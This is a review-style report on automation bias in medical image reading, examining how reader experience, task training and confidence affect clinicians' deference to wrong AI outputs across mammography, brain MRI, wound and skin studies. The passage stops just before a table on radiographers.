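# Who is most easily misled by wrong diagnostic AI: experience, confidence and workload

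## How a wrong AI output changes a reading

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a medical image or test result and returns a finding, such as a mark around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a probability of disease, or an estimate of how many cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In most clinical uses, a clinician makes the decision and treats the output as advice. On average, this advice can help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it.

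When the software is wrong, some clinicians overrule it and others follow it, some of whom give up a correct judgement to do so. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference, including years of practice, confidence, time pressure and fatigue. Each is a possible moderator, a factor that changes the size of an effect, which here is the harm that a wrong output does.

In this report, a reader is any clinician who interprets a medical image or test, whatever their profession. Task expertise means training and practice in the specific reading task, rather than years in medicine. A surgeon with thirty years' experience may have read very few mammograms. Case confidence is how sure a reader is of their own judgement on a particular case. Automation bias, an idea from aviation research, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence.

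Automation bias can produce a commission error, in which the reader follows a wrong output, or an omission error, in which the reader misses a finding because the software did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios on a simulated hospital system, and each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. In the wrong-advice condition, the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and raised a false alert against a safe one. Students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of those scenarios, and in 64% they withheld a safe drug because of the false alert. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should check every one against an on-screen drug reference.

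In the control condition, with no alerts, students still missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios but wrongly withheld a safe drug in only 7%. So most of the omissions would probably have happened anyway, while the false alerts accounted for nearly all of the commission errors.

### What a reader study is

Most of the evidence on diagnostic AI and its users comes from reader studies. Researchers assemble a set of cases with reference answers, from biopsies for example, and ask clinicians to interpret them with and without AI. In a sequential design, the reader commits to an answer, then sees the AI output and may revise. In a crossover design, the reader interprets the same cases twice, once with AI and once without, usually some weeks apart so that memory of the cases fades. Some researchers use a working AI system and whatever errors it makes. Others write the outputs themselves, which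 lets them choose how many are wrong and on which cases.

In a crossover study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detects) was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, because there were just ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

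Reader studies often include an unusually high share of AI errors. In a 2023 mammography experiment, for instance, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use. It is hard to say which way such conditions bias the results, because readers who see many errors may grow suspicious of the AI, while readers who know that no patient will be harmed may take less care. Reader studies are therefore better for comparing groups of readers under the same conditions than for estimating how often clinicians make mistakes in routine practice.

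### The steps of an assisted reading

An assisted reading can be divided into five steps. The reader forms a view of the case, notices that the AI output conflicts with it, looks at the image again, weighs the two opinions, and decides. A reader can skip any step except the decision.

Forming a view first matters because a reader who starts from the AI output may never have an independent opinion to compare with it. The output then acts as an anchor, pulling later judgement towards it. Sánchez contrasts clinicians who form hypotheses before consulting the system, and check any disagreement, with clinicians who defer to the system when they disagree with it. These are the two ends of a conceptual continuum, and nobody has sorted real clinicians along it. Experience has its clearest effect at this stage, because a practised reader is right more often before the AI plays any part. A hurried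 or tired reader may not form a view first at all.

A reader can notice a conflict with the AI only if their own view differs from its output. This makes omission errors hard to stop. If a reader overlooks a small cancer and the software doesn't mark it, nothing prompts a second look. The same is true when a reader independently makes the same mistake as the AI.

Checking the image again takes time and effort, and how much varies greatly with the task. A mark on a mammogram directs the reader to one region, but checking a complete diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone, as Sánchez points out. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from inside and outside medicine. They found automation bias in single tasks, although the prevailing view had been that it arises when people do several tasks at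 once. The single tasks were typically diagnostic ones in which the automated output was hard to verify, and they concluded that the bias is associated with the mental load of the decision.

Workload could affect this step, because checking is the easiest thing to drop. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. The passage reports earlier work on automation and contains no measurements of its own. Experience might help here, since a reader who knows what commonly imitates a tumour knows what to look for. But readers who check can still be misled. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues point to experiments in which some people consulted all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as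 "looking but not seeing".

An influential account by the human-factors researchers Lee and Moray treats reliance on automation as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in oneself. On this account, a reader who is unsure of their own opinion defers to the software more readily. Deferring helps when the software is good and the reader's confidence tracks their accuracy, because they then defer mostly on cases they were likely to get wrong. It goes badly when readers are unsure but right, or when the software fails on the same cases that make readers unsure.

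A reader's confidence before seeing the AI output should not be confused with their confidence afterwards. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose even on cases where they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. High confidence at the end of a reading may therefore come from the AI's advice, and does not show that the reader resisted it.

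A deadline might do harm by leading the reader to make the final decision before completing the earlier steps. An interface that records agreement unless the reader objects could have a similar effect.

The theory of technology dominance, which Arnold and Sutton published in 1998, combines several of these influences. It predicts that reliance on a decision aid falls with task experience and rises with task complexity, familiarity with the aid, and how well the aid fits the user's way of thinking. It also predicts that such aids worsen bias in novices and lessen it in experts. In a doctoral thesis on automation bias, Goddard found some evidence that task experience is protective, but also a study in which experience with the particular system made people monitor it less carefully. The two kinds of experience may therefore have opposite effects.

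If junior readers do worse than senior ones when the AI is wrong, their initial judgments may have been less accurate, they may have missed more when checking, or they may have given the AI more weight than it deserved. Only the last is deference in the strict sense, and comparing the groups' final accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Two measures of deference

The flip rate is the share of initially correct judgements that a reader changes to wrong ones after seeing wrong AI output. For example, if a reader's first answers are right in 150 of 200 readings, and the reader changes 45 of those to wrong ones after seeing wrong output, the flip rate is 45/150, or 30%. The other 50 readings are excluded because the first answer was already wrong.

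A sequential design gives this number directly, while a crossover design gives a noisier estimate. People sometimes read the same case differently the second time, so some of the apparent flips would have happened without any AI.

Many readings end in a number, and there the weight of advice is more informative. It expresses how far a reader moves from their own estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final − own) / (AI − own)

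Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees the AI's estimate of 20% and settles on 30%. The weight given to the AI's estimate is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reader kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the reader fully adopted the AI's. The weight is −1 if the pathologist reacts against the AI's estimate and goes up to 60%, and 1.5 if the pathologist overshoots it and ends at 10%. If the reader's original estimate equals the AI's, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

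Researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this can hide how strongly people react. They instead divide the size of the reader's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the AI's value. The result always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the reader moved toward the AI's value or away from it. The pathologist who went from 40% up to 60%, away from an AI value of 20%, would score 20 / (20 + 40), or 0.33, and would look mildly deferential.

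No single weight, meaning how far a reader moves from their first estimate toward the advice, is right in every case. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for well-meant, independent advice, while people on average move only about 30% of the way. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. A high weight does harm only when the AI's estimate is further from the truth than the reader's first estimate.

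The two measures can also give different results. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The pathologist who moved from 40% to 30% gave the AI a weight of 0.5 and stayed above that threshold. A colleague who moves from 28% to 24% on the same advice also gives it a weight of 0.5 but falls below the threshold, which is a flip if the sample was in fact adequate. A factor could therefore increase the weight readers give the AI without changing how often they flip, because most of their estimates are far from the threshold.

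### How often wrong advice wins

The usual figures for the size of the problem are old. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review of the field, and Goddard's thesis gives a fuller account. The search ended in January 2010 and found 74 studies, many of them from aviation. In four medical studies published between 1999 and 2006, clinicians changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one in 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. They were using text-based decision support and electronic reference sources, which are very different from current image-reading software. In the study with the 6% figure, the aid also led clinicians to change a wrong answer to the right one in 12% of cases.

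These percentages are lower than flip rates because they are shares of all cases. In the study with the 7% figure, only 29% of the clinicians' answers were correct to begin with, so losing 7 of every 29 means losing about 24% of the correct answers. Even this is not quite a flip rate, which would count only the cases where the aid was wrong. A recent figure from the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues has the same limitation. Wrong AI output overturned a correct first assessment in 38 of 560 assisted readings, about 7%, and the readings with and without AI were two weeks apart.

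Wrong advice is also often said to raise the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit this figure to the review by Lyell and Coiera, but the calculation is in Goddard's thesis. Goddard pooled four controlled studies, three on interpreting heart tracings and one on checking medication orders, and obtained a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Clinicians who saw wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who saw no advice. Most of that error was present without the advice, so the 54% alone overstates how often the advice misled clinicians.

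### Equal deference, unequal accuracy

The same confusion can make one group of readers look more gullible than another. Let p be a reader's accuracy without AI and f the flip rate. Assume for the moment that a wrong AI output never leads a wrong reader to the right answer. The reader then ends up right only by starting right and not flipping, so accuracy under wrong AI is

p × (1 − f)

The table applies this to three hypothetical readers.

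| Reader | Unaided accuracy (p) | Flip rate (f) | Accuracy under wrong AI | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 42% | 18 |
| B | 85% | 30% | 59.5% | 25.5 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 54% | 6 |

Readers A and B defer to the AI at the same rate, each abandoning three in ten correct judgements. A's accuracy falls to 42% and B's to 59.5%. Reporting only these final figures would make A seem more easily misled, while reporting only the percentage points lost would make B seem so, because B had more correct answers to lose. Reader C abandons correct judgements a third as often as B but still ends with lower accuracy.

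When a study reports accuracy but not individual changes of mind, one can rearrange the formula to estimate the flip rate as 1 − (accuracy under wrong AI / unaided accuracy). For A this gives 1 − 42/60, or 30%, which matches the true rate. The estimate assumes that wrong AI never corrects anyone. That is fairly safe for a yes-or-no question, because a reader who is wrong already agrees with the wrong output. It is less safe on a scale with several values, such as the BI-RADS category, the standard score radiologists use to rate how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer. On such a scale, a wrong reader may disagree with a wrong AI, look again, and get it right. If that happened in 10% of initially wrong readings, the estimated flip rate would drop to about 23% for A and 28% for B, making the weaker reader look more resistant even though both still flip 30% of the time.

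The unaided accuracy must also be measured on the same cases the AI got wrong. Working software may well fail mostly on difficult images, where readers are also less accurate than usual. Using a reader's overall accuracy for p would then make the estimated flip rate too high, and the overestimate would be largest for novices if difficult images reduce their accuracy more than experts'.

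## Years of experience among radiologists

Three research teams have compared how junior and senior radiologists read the same images with the same wrong AI output, two using mammograms and one using brain scans. A fourth team tested a group made up mostly of experienced radiologists. In all three comparisons, the least experienced readers followed wrong output most. False marks on brain scans hardly affected the most experienced readers, but on mammograms even they gave far fewer correct answers when the output was wrong.

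### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what looked like a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the advice. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

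The table shows results for three groups. Its figures for total experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and those for time spent reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Mean experience | Mean time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Degree of bias |
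|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

Every group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy was 60 percentage points lower for inexperienced readers and 37 points lower for very experienced readers. Out of 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, a very experienced reader rated about five correctly, and an inexperienced one about two. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers, but he called it surprising that highly experienced readers did worse too, in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

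The most experienced group had only five members, but their scores were fairly similar. The published standard deviations imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 34% to 57% for that group's accuracy when given wrong suggestions, 17% to 33% for the middle group and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group. The most experienced group's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which radiologists took part, although it is still based on a dozen mammograms.

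The label "moderately experienced" somewhat overstates the middle group's experience. Its members had about twice as many years in the profession as the beginners, but they had been reading mammograms for little more than a year. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, they scored only five points higher than the beginners. Practice with mammograms may matter more here than years in the profession.

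The "degree of bias" measures how strongly a reader's ratings followed the system's suggestions, with higher scores meaning more following. The three means in the table cover only suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was, the kind of commission error that sends healthy women for extra tests. On these, the inexperienced group scored significantly higher than each of the other two. The score is useful for ranking the groups, but it is not a percentage and can't be converted into a flip rate. The three means also don't show whether experience offers the same protection against falsely reassuring suggestions.

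### How much of the gap is skill

Dratsch and colleagues never had their readers rate the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In their results, a beginner who adopted a wrong suggestion therefore looks the same as one who would have chosen that category anyway.

The groups could have differed in skill even though they all scored close to 80% when the system's suggestion was correct, because a correct suggestion helps most when the reader would otherwise have been wrong. Someone who knew nothing about mammograms and copied every suggestion would score 100% on those cases and 0% when the suggestion was wrong.

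The formula p × (1 − f), unaided accuracy multiplied by the share of correct judgements that readers keep, shows roughly how large a difference in skill would explain the whole gap. Suppose the very experienced readers would have rated 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own. Ending at 45.5% then implies a flip rate of about 43%. With the same flip rate, the inexperienced readers would have had to start at about 35% to end at 19.8%. That is possible for people with five months of practice, but it is a very large difference. If they had started at 60% instead, their flip rate would have been about 67%. These calculations ignore cases where a wrong suggestion happened to move a reader from a wrong rating to the correct one.

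Skill probably explains part of the gap and deference another part, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. Extra deference among the inexperienced readers would not be surprising, because they gave the system a median score of nine out of ten for accuracy and gave their own ratings two out of ten.

An experiment in Milan comes closer to separating the two. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology published it in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes it in detail. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the parts of the image that most influenced the software. At least a month passed between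 readings. This study used real AI, but the researchers had shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

In half of the altered readings, the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding. The least experienced pair followed the wrong category in 41.7% of these readings, and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. In the other half, the radiologist gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues counted how often radiologists then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong category. The rate was 38.3% for the least experienced pair and 28.3% for the most experienced.

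The second pair of figures is better evidence of deference, because a change of mind counted only if the reader had first been right. A lack of skill should therefore have lowered the junior readers' rate, but it was still higher. Both rates are shares of all the altered readings, so the flip rates among initially correct readings must have been at least as high.

The design is better than the Cologne one, but each group had only two radiologists. The published totals imply 60 altered readings for each pair in each condition, so the contrast is 25 readings against 18 in one condition and 23 against 17 in the other. Pooling the conditions gives a difference of about 11 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −1 to 23. That interval is too narrow because it treats each pair's 120 readings as independent. One unusually stubborn or trusting radiologist could have produced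 the difference.

With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed the wrong category in 20.0% of the readings where the AI came first, less than half their earlier rate. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six, so the gap between the two pairs nearly closed. These results do not establish that juniors defer mainly because they cannot see what the AI is responding to, since the heatmaps always came last, on examinations that the radiologists had already read twice. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original assessment, they may also have clashed with the altered category and exposed the error, which would not happen with a genuine mistake by the software.

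### False marks on brain scans

A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause severe bleeding. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied how radiologists respond when software marks an aneurysm that isn't there. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries, once alone and once with a commercial program, on average 45 days apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, all of them the program's own mistakes.

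Three readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists with two to three years, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists with four, six and 14 years. They rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The researchers had shown them five correct examples to build trust and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which left them little chance to form their own view first.

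The table gives each group's results without AI and then with it. The first two columns of results cover the places the software falsely marked, with 30 ratings per group. The last two cover all the scans, where specificity is the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the reader correctly cleared.

| Group | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" | Follow-up MRI recommended | Sensitivity | Specificity |
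|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

Without the AI, the three groups were about equally willing to call the places it falsely marked clear. The false marks cut the residents' share of "certainly no aneurysm" ratings from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the neuroradiologists' share stayed at 63.3%. Because the groups started level on these places, this is the clearest sign in the radiology experiments that experience affects deference itself.

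The effect on the residents was partly a loss of certainty. A move from 1 to 2 on the scale means going from "certainly not" to "likely not", so the reader still considers the artery healthy. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few scans the drop was not statistically significant. Their recommendations changed more clearly. They asked for a follow-up MRI at 21 of the 30 falsely marked places, compared with nine when they read alone. Doubt was enough for a resident to recommend another scan for a healthy patient, even without accepting the AI's diagnosis.

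The residents also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms when reading alone and all of them with AI. The more senior groups had almost nothing to gain because they already found nearly every one. Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the software had missed, so taking the marks seriously helped readers find the aneurysms in the study. A resident who distrusted all marks to avoid being misled by the false ones would have lost that benefit.

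The specialists may not be as immune as they appear. The count of 19 ratings both before and after is a net figure, so a few ratings could have changed in each direction. Kim and colleagues also defined the right answer as what two senior neuroradiologists agreed on after viewing the same scans, which gave an advantage to readers with the same training. Only one patient had a more definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries after an injection of dye. The most senior of the nine readers, who supplied a third of the very experienced group's ratings, agreed completely with the two neuroradiologists even without AI.

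Ignoring an AI mark is also easier in an experiment than in a hospital. Two of the radiologists told the researchers that fear of legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. Kim and colleagues attribute such comments to some of the more experienced readers. A specialist may correctly judge a mark to be false and still order a follow-up scan, which leaves the patient no better off than with a resident who believed the AI.

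*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, found a similar split between judgement and action among radiology residents who assessed breast images alongside misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the management plan to fit the wrong estimate. Most of the evidence on experience compares only diagnoses, so it could make readers look more resistant to wrong AI advice than they are.

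### Cancers that the software missed

The eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, in which sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the AI missed, tested experienced readers. The ten British screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the middle half had between seven and 25 years, according to *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten people are too few to show whether readers with 25 years' experience did better than those with seven, but the result shows that even experienced readers can become much less accurate when the AI misses a cancer.

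The test set included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The median reader found ten of them alone and five or six with AI. That drop gives a rough flip rate of 45%, close to the 43% that the very experienced readers in Cologne would have had if their unaided accuracy was 80%. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the tasks and assumptions differ so much.

Taib and colleagues also included 14 women without cancer whose images the software had wrongly marked. The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas it should have fallen if they had deferred to these marks. In an editorial reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser says that experienced readers showed good judgement about false marks but were misled when marks were missing.

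That may give the readers too much credit. Their specificity without AI was 21%, meaning they recalled about 11 of these 14 healthy women, so the images must have looked suspicious to people as well as to the software. The program also displayed a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marked anything that scored 10 or more, so a mark did not necessarily mean that a recall was advised. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area on it without AI, but only two did so with AI, and the low scores may well have reassured them.

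On that interpretation, both results have the same cause, because readers who took a low score or a missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer would recall fewer healthy women and fewer women with cancer. But every reader used the AI in the second session, so a general reluctance to recall patients in that session would have had the same effect. The set had only six normal mammograms that the software had correctly not flagged, too few to tell which explanation is right.

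The eye-tracking data give some idea of why readers missed the cancers. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That is a drop of about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. A slightly less active search seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

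These readers had long experience of mammograms but, as Hall notes, little of working with AI, so the effect did not depend on years of using reliable software. Clauser's editorial raises the possibility that a well-performing system could make experienced radiologists less alert to later changes in its performance, for instance after an update.

### Why experts resisted one error and fell for another

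A false aneurysm mark points to one place, so a specialist can often rule it out by looking there. All ten false marks in the Munich scans were on normal anatomy that resembles an aneurysm: loops in an artery, small funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and fine branches that run into the brain. Neuroradiologists know these lookalikes well, and the readers could reconstruct the arteries in three dimensions. A resident may not know what else the shape could be, and asking for another scan is then fairly sensible.

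Dismissing false marks is a large part of reading scans for aneurysms. Kim and colleagues consider a screening population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm and software that detects 91.2% of affected patients and correctly clears 83.5% of the others. Out of every 1,000 people, it would flag about 18 with an aneurysm and 162 without one. Specialists who read these scans have therefore had plenty of practice telling real aneurysms from false alarms, whether the suspicion comes from a program or a colleague.

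A BI-RADS category is much harder to check because it sums up a whole examination, and the boundary between neighbouring categories is a matter of judgement. The very experienced readers in Cologne disagreed with the reference category in nearly one case in five even when the system had suggested the right one. When an expert hesitates between two categories, no single feature in the image decides between them, so an outside opinion can influence the choice. Giving that opinion some weight would be reasonable if the source were usually right, as the first ten suggestions had led these readers to believe.

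The experts' drop from 82.3% to 45.5% may also overstate the clinical harm, which could be much smaller. The scoring measures agreement with the reference category and counts any departure as an error, whatever it would mean for the patient. Categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy, so confusing them changes little, while moving a woman from category 2 to category 3 adds a follow-up examination within months. An expert who followed the AI only on the harmless distinctions would lose as many points as a beginner who followed it on the serious ones.

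When the software misses a cancer, the radiologist has no mark to check. Experience can then help only by improving the radiologist's own search, and the lack of a mark may make them less confident in what they find. This would explain how an experienced radiologist could easily reject a false mark but still pass over a cancer that the software missed.

Skill may also have reduced deference indirectly, by letting specialists see during the experiments how often the software was wrong. Half of the Munich scans had a false mark. A neuroradiologist who recognised the first few as false would soon have grown wary of the program, whereas a resident who couldn't recognise them had no reason to. No one has tested this, but it would mean that experts are better protected against software that makes frequent, visible errors than against software that rarely errs.

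The comparison between tasks also depends on only five very experienced radiologists in Cologne, two in Milan and three in Munich. Kim and colleagues found that false marks had a significant effect on the residents but not on the specialists, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups. In a much larger study, of 140 radiologists, years of experience did not reliably predict how AI affected a reader.

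## Training in the task: students, generalists and specialists

Radiologists tend to gain seniority and practice with a particular kind of image together, so experiments on them rarely show which of the two protects them from wrong AI output. The two are easier to separate elsewhere in medicine. An emergency physician with twenty years' experience may look at chest X-rays every day and still have less training in reading them than a newly qualified radiologist, and a senior ward nurse may never have taken a course in wound care. If seniority protects people, both should resist wrong output better than their juniors do, but if task expertise matters instead, they may be as easily misled as a student.

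### Training and age in wound care

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, showed photographs of chronic wounds to 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. They asked them whether the skin at the edge of each wound was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. Participants first judged six images without AI, which measured their skill, and then six with an AI recommendation. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that the AI could make mistakes.

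Participants without a certificate in wound care agreed with 45.8% of the wrong recommendations, while those with one agreed with 29.1%. Age made almost no difference. Participants under 40 agreed with 37.6% and older participants with 39.9%, and this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics.

Some of the advantage of training is skill. Kücking and colleagues allowed for this by including each participant's unaided score in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant. The gap between people with and without the certificate shrank from 16.7 percentage points to 12.5 (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6), so skill, profession and the other measured characteristics account for about a quarter of the gap. The real share is probably larger, because a score from six images measures skill only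 roughly, and any skill it misses can appear to be an effect of the certificate.

In the same model, physicians had a 9.1-point advantage over nurses. By these estimates, a nurse with the certificate would agree with wrong recommendations about as often as a physician without it, or slightly less often. The certificate was not assigned at random, though, and people who choose to train in wound care may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

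A later paper from the same group complicates the result for age. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses on the same wound task. The two papers' samples probably overlap, so they should not count as independent evidence. When clinicians saw an AI recommendation, the strongest predictor of a correct answer was whether the recommendation was right, with an odds ratio of 10. A clinician with a 50% chance of answering correctly under a wrong recommendation would have about a 91% chance under a right one.

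The clinician's characteristics had much smaller effects. From the same starting point of 50%, accuracy rises to 71% with high unaided skill (odds ratio 2.44), 65% with longer work experience (1.89), and 58% with a relevant qualification (1.40). Age again had no significant effect. Work experience evidently reflects something that age does not, so the earlier result for age is weak grounds for dismissing seniority altogether.

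These odds ratios describe who answered correctly overall, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they don't show who was best at resisting wrong recommendations. To find that out, the researchers would have to test whether skill or experience helped more when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right.

Following the AI may also have been reasonable for the least skilled of these people. According to *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, the software did significantly better at this task than low-performing participants, and users without the qualification or a focus on wound care may benefit most from it. In the first experiment, however, always following the AI would have been right only half the time.

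### Forming an opinion or checking one

People trained in a diagnostic task can form their own opinion and compare it with the AI's. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), Orson Xu, who led a large experiment on skin diagnosis, says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. A non-expert who does this has no earlier opinion to check wrong advice against.

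A novice can defer to diagnostic AI more often than a specialist does, even if both trust it equally. Suppose two readers both believe that the AI is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Working alone, one reader is right 55% of the time and the other 90%. If neither can tell which cases the AI gets wrong, the weaker reader does best by always following it and the stronger one by always ignoring it. The weaker reader will look gullible only in the cases where the AI is wrong.

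*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two experiments. In one, 623 people with no medical background judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a naevus (an ordinary mole). Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, similar images or text from a language model.

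Without AI, these people were right 69.7% of the time. A wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when shown alone and by 21.1 points when shown with a language-model explanation. Assuming their unaided accuracy on those images would have been the usual 69.7%, they lost about 21% of their correct judgements with the prediction alone and 30% with the explanation. The explanations rarely included invented features, but they often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly, such as a mole whose halves did not quite match. A lay reader had no way to judge how much that mattered.

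In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of a wider range of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient because they benefited from the AI whether it was right or wrong. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy rose by 17.7% with language-model explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

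This evidence that training is protective is weaker than it looks. The two groups did different tasks, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The physicians' task was so hard that, without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. They had been in practice for an average of six years but were near-novices at these images.

The physicians had few correct answers to lose, because only 11.5% of their unaided diagnoses were right. Together they saw some 380 wrong predictions, about two and a half each, and at that accuracy they would have got about 44 of those cases right alone. If they had given up correct answers at the lay people's rate of 21%, they would have lost about nine. A loss that small would be hard to detect, and a few lucky corrections would hide it. The physicians had many wrong diagnoses to correct, and even a wrong prediction could help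 by prompting a second look.

A fairer test would give the same task to people with different amounts of training. For this purpose, Xu and colleagues recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task, but the widely reported contrast is between physicians and lay people.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that an independent opinion matters. They randomly assigned participants either to answer before seeing the AI's prediction or to see it from the start. When the AI was wrong, seeing its prediction from the start led to worse results among both lay people and physicians, so clinical training did not eliminate this effect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says that the persuasive effect fades with clinical training "sharply, though not completely".

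Zewe reports that the researchers also found that the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. That fits the example of the two readers. Part of the effect may also be arithmetic, because a weak reader disagrees with a mostly accurate AI more often than a strong reader does, and so has more chances to defer.

### Student and qualified radiographers

Radiographers take X-ray images, and some also report on what the images show. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to decide whether X-rays of the arm or hand showed an abnormality. Giving both groups the same task avoids the main difficulty with the skin experiments. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21 and answered first alone, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the AI's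 yes-or-no verdict and confidence level. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations.

The table shows accuracy on the examinations that the AI got wrong. The last column gives the flip rate, estimated from the drop in accuracy. This estimate is fairly safe because the question was yes-or-no.

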